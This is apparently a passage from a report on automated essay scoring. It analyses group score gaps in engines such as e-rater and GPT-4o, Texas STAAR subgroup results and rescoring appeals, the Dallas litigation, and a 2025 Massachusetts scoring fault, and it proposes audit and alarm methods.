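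Later ETS research suggested that e-rater contributed to the differences because it was too lenient on grammatical errors, gave too much credit for length and occasionally undervalued content. Ramineni and Williamson also cite the conditional rules that raters seem to follow. A rater might, for instance, give no more than a 3 to any essay full of serious grammatical errors, while e-rater lets length make up for them. A group whose essays are often both long and ungrammatical would then score higher with e-rater than with human raters. African American test takers score lower with e-rater, so their gap needs a different explanation, perhaps shorter essays or content that e-rater undervalued. Ramineni and Williamson offered their causes as hypotheses and considered that e-rater, the raters or both might be at fault.

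### How much of a gap reaches the reported score

Ramineni and Williamson report that using e-rater only as a check prevented any adverse effect on test takers' scores, either on single essays or on the whole writing section.

The table compares the three possible roles. The sole and contributory rows follow directly from the measured gaps, assuming equal weights and no adjudication. The last two rows add each gap to the invented model of GRE check scoring described earlier, in which 43 percent of essays need a second reading when the engine has no bias.

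| | Mainland China, issue essay | African American test takers, argument essay |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on average score if e-rater's is the sole score | +0.45 | −0.20 |
| Effect if it is a contributory score | +0.23 | −0.10 |
| Effect if it is a check score | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Essays needing a second reading under check scoring | 54% | 46% |

A small part of the gap remains under check scoring because a biased engine still influences which human scores get a second reading. In the model, with a gap of +0.45, the check flags 97 percent of human ratings that are a point too low but only 56 percent of those that are a point too high. The remaining effect of 0.03 points is small enough to be consistent with ETS's finding that no group exceeded its limit under check scoring.

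Essays from the affected group also need more human readings, about 11 more per 100 for the larger gap. ETS's published rates are for all test takers, so the figure for each group may differ. The extra readings mostly burden the program, though some test takers may wait longer for their results.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

LLM scores can differ between groups even when the model has not been trained on a program's human scores. Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, studied "zero-shot" scoring, in which the model is given no sample essays. The Hechinger Report described a June 2024 draft of their research at ETS, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 13,121 argumentative essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. GPT-4o used the same rubric and six-point scale as the expert raters, and neither was given the students'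 race or ethnicity.

GPT-4o gave essays an average score of 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters. The gap was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students but about 1.1 for Asian American students, whose average was 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from human raters. Adding 0.9 to every GPT-4o score would make the overall averages match, but the average for Asian American students would still be about 0.2 points below the human average for that group.

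Johnson and Zhang did not know why GPT-4o scored Asian American students lower, relative to the average, than the raters did. GPT-4o may have compressed the scale. It gave only three essays a 6, while the raters gave 732, and this would most affect Asian American students, who were the strongest writers in the collection. Their human average was 0.6 points above the overall average, but their GPT-4o average was only 0.4 above it. Shrinking all differences by a third would produce that result. However, it would also produce different gaps between human and GPT-4o scores for white, Black and Hispanic students unless their human averages were similar. A better test would compare essays of equal quality by students from different groups. Even if compression is the whole explanation, the students affected would still receive lower scores.

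Sample essays might reduce the problem, but in The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, ChatGPT still gave no essay the top score of 6, even though it was given a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received that score.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so its gap is a reason to test current models, not an estimate of how they would score. Earlier engines erred in the opposite direction. Besides e-rater, The Hechinger Report mentions a 2021 system built on BERT, an older language model, that scored Asian American students' answers on a reading test higher than people did. A testing program therefore can't assume that a new engine's gap will match the last one's in size or even direction. It can test each new engine on essays whose writers' backgrounds are on record. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your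 Identity?*, used one such collection, PERSUADE, to examine a trained model by gender, race and English-learner status after it had performed well overall.

### Texas results by student group

The Texas Education Agency checked seven overlapping groups in its spring 2024 random sample. The figures below are averages across the eight essay tests. A positive standardized mean difference (SMD) means the engine scored the group higher than raters did. Emergent bilingual students are those still learning English.

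| Student group | Ideas: exact agreement | Ideas: QWK | Ideas: SMD | Conventions: exact agreement | Conventions: QWK | Conventions: SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 52.0% | 0.88 | +0.04 | 56.3% | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Male | 55.7% | 0.89 | +0.03 | 59.5% | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Black | 56.8% | 0.88 | +0.03 | 59.9% | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Latino | 55.0% | 0.88 | +0.03 | 58.5% | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| White | 50.8% | 0.87 | +0.02 | 55.4% | 0.82 | −0.03 |
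| Economically disadvantaged | 56.2% | 0.88 | +0.03 | 59.5% | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Emergent bilingual | 57.3% | 0.87 | +0.04 | 60.0% | 0.82 | +0.01 |

These gaps are very small, and there is no sign that the engine gave Black, Latino, poorer or emergent bilingual students lower scores than raters did. Exact agreement was highest for emergent bilingual students, but their QWK was no higher than other groups'. Probably more of their essays got a zero, which is an easy score to agree on.

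Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in averages across eight tests. On third-grade conventions, the engine's SMD was −0.15 for white students, compared with −0.08 for Latino students and −0.10 overall. On English I conventions, it was −0.13 for white students and −0.04 for emergent bilingual students. Both results for white students passed because Texas applies its overall limit of 0.15 to groups as well, but they would have failed the limit of 0.10 that ETS used for groups on the GRE. On one short reading question, however, the engine scored white third-graders 0.15 higher than raters did.

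The only failures were on a short question in English II, where the engine's exact agreement with raters fell more than the allowed 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two human raters. The gap was 5.5 points for boys and 5.8 for emergent bilingual students.

The state did not report results for Asian students, although earlier engines had their largest gaps with Asian and Asian American writers. It had other essays to analyze, since each test's sample included about 3,400 to 4,000 by students outside the three racial and ethnic groups it reported. The results also leave out the automatic zeros, so they can't show whether the rules on very short, copied or Spanish-language essays made some groups lose points that a rater would have given.

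### Auditing an engine for group gaps

A testing program should choose the groups before it sees any results, and include those whose essays earlier engines scored inaccurately. Human raters then score a random sample of each group's essays without seeing the engine's scores, and the program compares the human and engine scores for each group and task.

Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, recommend comparing both the average signed error and the accuracy across groups. The average signed error shows whether the engine scores a group too high or too low. Accuracy shows whether the engine makes larger errors on one group's essays, even if those errors cancel out on average. Debelak and Ziegler also treat essay topics as groups, and found signs of unfairness between topics in a model they tested.

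The sample must be large enough to tell a real gap from chance. If engine and human scores have the same spread and correlate at *r*, the 95 percent margin of error on the SMD for *n* essays is about

1.96 × √(2(1 − r)/n)

With a correlation of 0.80, this gives:

| Essays from the group | Margin of error on the SMD |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.18 |
| 150 | ±0.10 |
| 600 | ±0.05 |
| 2,400 | ±0.03 |

For a limit of 0.10 on the standardized mean difference (SMD), about 600 essays per group and task is a reasonable minimum. With only 150, an engine whose true SMD is 0.15 would pass about one time in six, and an engine with no gap would fail about one time in 20. If a group makes up 2 percent of test takers, a simple random sample would need 30,000 essays to include 600 from that group. Drawing extra essays at random from within the group requires far fewer in total. Pooling several prompts also works,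 but it can hide a gap on one of them.

ETS's limit of 0.10 is better for groups than Texas's 0.15 because a group gap changes how people rank against one another, while an overall shift affects everyone alike. The program should also compare the groups directly, because two groups at +0.09 and −0.09 would both pass even though the engine has moved them 0.18 apart.

When a group fails the check comparing human and engine scores, experts should first rescore a sample of its essays without knowing the earlier scores or the writers' group. If the experts agree with the engine, the raters need retraining. If they agree with the raters, the program has three choices.

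Retraining the engine on more essays from the group may help, but only if the engine can measure what it has been missing. An engine that is too lenient on grammar, for example, may need a better measure of grammar. The program should not add or subtract points by group, because identical essays would then get different scores depending on the writer's group.

A testing program can send more essays to human raters, selecting them by the features that cause the score differences, such as great length combined with many errors, instead of by the writer's identity. It can also use the engine's score only to check the human score, instead of counting it toward the final score. This second change is the quickest remedy where a person already reads every essay.

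**Withdrawing the engine from that task** is the safest choice in machine-first scoring until a retrained engine passes the audit, because most of the gap goes straight into reported scores. E-rater's gap for test takers from mainland China was largest on issue essays. A program with a similar pattern could have people score that task and keep the engine for the others, provided it passes the audit on them.

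## Rescoring on appeal and tracing scoring failures

An appeal concerns a single essay, unlike an audit, which covers thousands at once. It usually starts when a parent or teacher reads the essay and doubts its score.

### How an appeal works in Texas

Parents and school staff in Texas can question the score of any written answer, but only the district's testing staff can request a rescore. A person then rescores the answer, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The agency's *Reporting Events*, a guide for district coordinators, states that the district pays $50 only if the score does not improve. Rescoring can raise a score but never lower it, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

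*STAAR and AI*, from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional service centers, explains that a higher score counts toward a school's A to F rating only if the district requests rescoring within a set window. A later request can still raise the student's own score.

The fee is older than machine scoring. San Antonio Report quotes one explanation for it, that the state doesn't want districts to send everything back. The fee also makes a student's chance of a second reading depend on whether someone will risk $50. Ben Jones, principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, where most students come from low-income families, thought parents there were unlikely to risk it. The district did so for 59 of the school's students. Twenty-two scores rose, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it.

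Neither agency document says whether the rereader can see the first score. This is a serious omission, because examiners in the British experiments gave marks closer to the earlier ones when they could see them. If Texas rereaders can see the original score, some wrong scores will probably remain unchanged after an appeal.

### What the rescoring figures show

Rescoring requests on the reading tests have multiplied since the state began using the engine. The figures for 2024 and 2026 come from Menchaca (2026), *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading*. The number of scores raised in 2025 comes from The Dallas Morning News, which published it while some reviews were still under way.

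| Spring tests | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | not given | not given |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 | about 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | about 21% |

Rescoring requests grew 23-fold in two years, but that is poor evidence that scoring got worse. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the increase to superintendents telling one another that they could ask. Rachel White, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, sees a trust problem, with more educators disagreeing with their students' scores. Both may be right. The falling success rate suggests that districts are now submitting weaker cases along with the strong ones.

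Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of the same Tribune article, adds that more than 250 districts and charter networks sent in tests and that nearly 90 percent of them had at least one score raised. The second figure means little, because if each request has a 21 percent chance of success, a district that sends in only ten tests has about a 90 percent chance of at least one higher score.

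Some appealed scores would rise even if nobody had made a mistake. In the random sample from spring 2024, the engine's score for ideas matched the raters' on 54 percent of essays. The two averages were close, so the engine's score was presumably lower than the raters' in about half of the mismatches. If the state had reread essays picked at random and kept only the increases, roughly a fifth of them would have gained points for ideas alone. First scores given by humans are no more consistent. Two Texas raters match on about two-thirds of single scores, but the state adds two raters' scores together, and by a rough calculation the totals from two separate pairs of raters would match on only 50 to 60 percent of essays.

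Districts request rescoring for tests whose scores look wrong to them or fall just short of a performance level, so their success rate should be well above the 21 percent seen in 2026. Perhaps districts are not very good at spotting wrong scores, the engine has improved since 2024, or rereaders hesitate to change a score they can see. The published figures fit all three explanations.

State officials prefer to cite a smaller percentage. San Angelo LIVE! reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of all open-ended answers on the 2026 reading tests had their scores changed. This is not an error rate either, because the state did not reread most of the other answers.

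### Why the 58–42 split does not rank machine against human

Of the 2026 scores that rose, computers had originally given 58 percent and people 42 percent. It is tempting to conclude that the engine makes more mistakes. It is just as tempting to point out that people score only about a quarter of the answers, and to conclude that they make more. Neither follows without a figure that the state has not published, which is how many of the *appealed* tests each had scored first. The table shows what the same 13,300 increases would mean under three assumptions:

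| Share of appealed tests first scored by computer | Computer scores that rose on appeal | Human scores that rose on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 75% | 16% | 35% |

The engine looks worse than people in the first row and much better in the last.

Even the missing figure would not settle the matter, because people and the engine score different essays. Texas sends raters the essays on which the engine has the lowest confidence, and raters agree with each other less often on these. A human first score is therefore more likely to change on a second reading, even if a person was the best available judge of that essay. Districts may also appeal machine scores for different reasons than human scores, such as distrust of the computer.

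### The Dallas dispute

The Dallas school district has appealed scores on a large scale for three years. In 2024 it asked the state to review more than 4,600 answers, and about 43 percent gained points. That figure counts answers, and a reading test has three written ones, which is probably how one district's total could exceed the 2,758 requests made statewide that spring. In 2025 the district sent 5,420 tests, and 35 percent received higher scores. Superintendent Stephanie Elizalde said that year that two such years made a pattern. In 2026 the district sent more than 5,100 tests, and 34 percent received higher scores.

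The agency replied to Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district, where scores had risen on about 37 percent of 79 tests. An official wrote that writing scores naturally vary, that human scores also change on appeal, and that districts usually submit only tests with a reasonable chance of a change. Rinehart accepted the point about variation but objected that the A to F ratings treat every score as exact. If many scores would move by a point on another reading, as the agency's defense implies, a single point should not decide a school's grade or whether a student takes a remedial class. Dallas officials estimated in 2026 that requested and automatic rescores together had raised the ratings of five campuses.

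In August 2024 five districts, later joined by 28 more, sued Education Commissioner Mike Morath to block that year's school ratings, arguing in part that machine scoring was unreliable. A trial court sided with them. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the claims against Morath in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The state had called testing specialists, including Andrew Ho of Harvard, who testified that the engine does better than a second human reader would. The districts had called only school administrators, who described results they found unexpected, such as an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science. The court held that such doubts cannot replace expert evidence.

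Chief Justice Scott Brister also discussed the rescoring figures in his opinion, writing that a changed score can show whether the engine and a human grader agreed, but not necessarily which of them was "right".

This is correct about any single score, and the rule against lowering scores makes it more important. When the rereader would have given a lower score, the original stands, so the public sees only the disagreements that raised a score. Appeals would therefore make an engine seem too harsh even if it erred equally in both directions. The court was deciding whether Morath had exceeded the commissioner's legal powers, and the districts had brought it no expert evidence, so its ruling is not a finding that the engine was accurate.

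The pattern of score changes can also reveal more than any single change. Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85 percent received higher scores. In nearly 40 percent of cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70 percent of appealed third-grade tests. The district's overall success rate was about 35 percent, or about 30 percent without third grade.

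Ordinary disagreement does not produce results like these. In 2024 the engine and the raters were more than one point apart on ideas for only about a tenth of the essays in the random sample, so a four-point gap should be rare. The court could not have considered the third-grade results, because its evidence came from a hearing in September 2024, before those students took the test. These results are the strongest sign in the Texas appeals that something specific went wrong. One possible cause is the automatic zero, which no person checks and which affects the youngest students most. A rereader who overturned a zero could easily add four points. This is only a guess, but the agency could test it by counting how many of the large increases started as automatic zeros.

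### What a blind random sample would add

To interpret the appeals, Texas needs to know what happens when people rescore essays that nobody appealed. It could draw 2,000 essays at random from those the engine scored alone and another 2,000 from those that people scored. New raters would score these and the appealed essays in one mixed queue, without knowing the first score, whether a person or the engine gave it, or which essays were appeals. The state would record new scores that were lower as well as those that were higher, even if it never lowered a student's score as a result.

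With 2,000 essays in a group, the estimated share whose scores rise would be accurate to within about two percentage points. If scores rose for 20 percent of the random engine-scored essays and fell for a similar share, an appeal rate of 21 percent would reflect ordinary disagreement. If scores rose for only 5 percent, the districts would be finding real mistakes. The exercise would add 4,000 essays, about 6 percent of the number of appeals in 2026.

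It still would not compare the engine and the raters fairly, because the essays that people score include the harder ones. For a fair comparison, the state could use its existing 10 percent random sample, which both have scored, and ask a panel of experts to judge the essays on which the scores differ, without telling them which score came from the engine.

Texas automatically rescores essays by students who are one point below the next performance level, so it already has some data on essays that districts did not choose. Texas Education Agency (2026) announced a one-time report that would show districts the original and updated scores from the first round, in December 2025. A statewide summary would show how often rescoring raises a score when no one has complained, although students near a cutoff in December, when many are retaking the test, are not typical of those who test in the spring.

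Menchaca (2026), in *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*, reports on a separate 2026 review in which experts rechecked very short typed answers, such as a word or a number, on more than 1.6 million exams. About 27,200 students, or 1.7 percent, gained credit. The engine had not scored any of the answers whose scores changed, so the review is not evidence about machine scoring. The advantage of checking every exam is that the 1.7 percent rate describes all the exams in the review, whereas rates from appeals describe only the exams that were appealed.

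### The 2025 failure in Massachusetts

Massachusetts had a scoring failure with a clear cause. Each summer the state sends preliminary results from its MCAS tests to districts, which have a "discrepancy period" to report problems. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not match their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

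The district told the state, and the state's contractor, Cognia, investigated. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reported that a temporary technical issue had caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The article also says that one or two students were affected in each of these districts, but its totals imply about ten. Cognia rescored the essays, and the state had resolved the problem by early August, before families normally get full reports in the fall.

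People were already scoring 10 percent of the essays to check the engine. If the errors fell evenly, that sample would have held about 140 of the mis-scored essays among 75,000 human readings. Even if every one of the 140 had lost six points, the engine's average in the sample would have fallen by

140 × 6/75,000 = 0.011 points

on a seven-point scale. No program would notice such a change, and the usual limits on agreement would not have caught it either.

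Crocker-Roberge suggested afterward that having people score 10 percent of essays might not be enough for high-stakes results. More human scoring would protect more students, because people would read more of the faulty essays. But a larger sample would have the same weakness as a warning system. With 20 percent, the state would have had 280 faulty essays among 150,000, and the average would have moved by the same amount.

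The evidence was almost certainly in the sample. If a fault hits *n* essays and people read a random 10 percent, the chance that they read at least one faulty essay is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This probability is already 90 percent when *n* is 22, and it is nearly 100 percent when *n* is 1,400. The program needed a rule that required someone to look at even a single large gap.

### An alarm for single large gaps

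Such a rule could simply require a supervisor to look at an essay the same day whenever the rater and the engine differ by four points or more on a seven-point scale, and to find out why they differ. Sometimes the rater will have hit the wrong key. If one in ten of the faulty essays in the Massachusetts sample had a gap that large, the rule would have flagged about 14 of them, and the first might have been enough to expose the fault.

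A program should also calculate its averages by batch, because a temporary fault is likely to affect essays scored around the same time. Suppose all 1,400 misscored essays were in one batch of 5,000 and lost three points each on average. The 10 percent sample from that batch would contain 500 essays, about 140 of them misscored. The engine's average for the sample would be about 0.84 points too low, which would be obvious even though the same errors don't show up in the average for the whole season.

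Both checks depend on essays that people read. For the other 90 percent, software can look for scores that make no sense, such as a zero for an essay of normal length with no flag to explain it, or a zero for a student who did well on the rest of the test. An essay that deserved a six would probably have fit the first description. Sending these cases to a rater would add little work, because there should be few of them.

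The program also needs records that let it use one bad score to find others. For each essay, it should keep the engine version, the time of scoring, any flags, and every score with the reader who gave it. The Lowell complaint concerned three essays, and the investigation that followed led to corrections for about 1,400. When an appeal adds four points to a Texas third-grader's score, the program should likewise search for other essays with the same flag, engine version and scoring date, including those from families and districts that never asked for a rescore.
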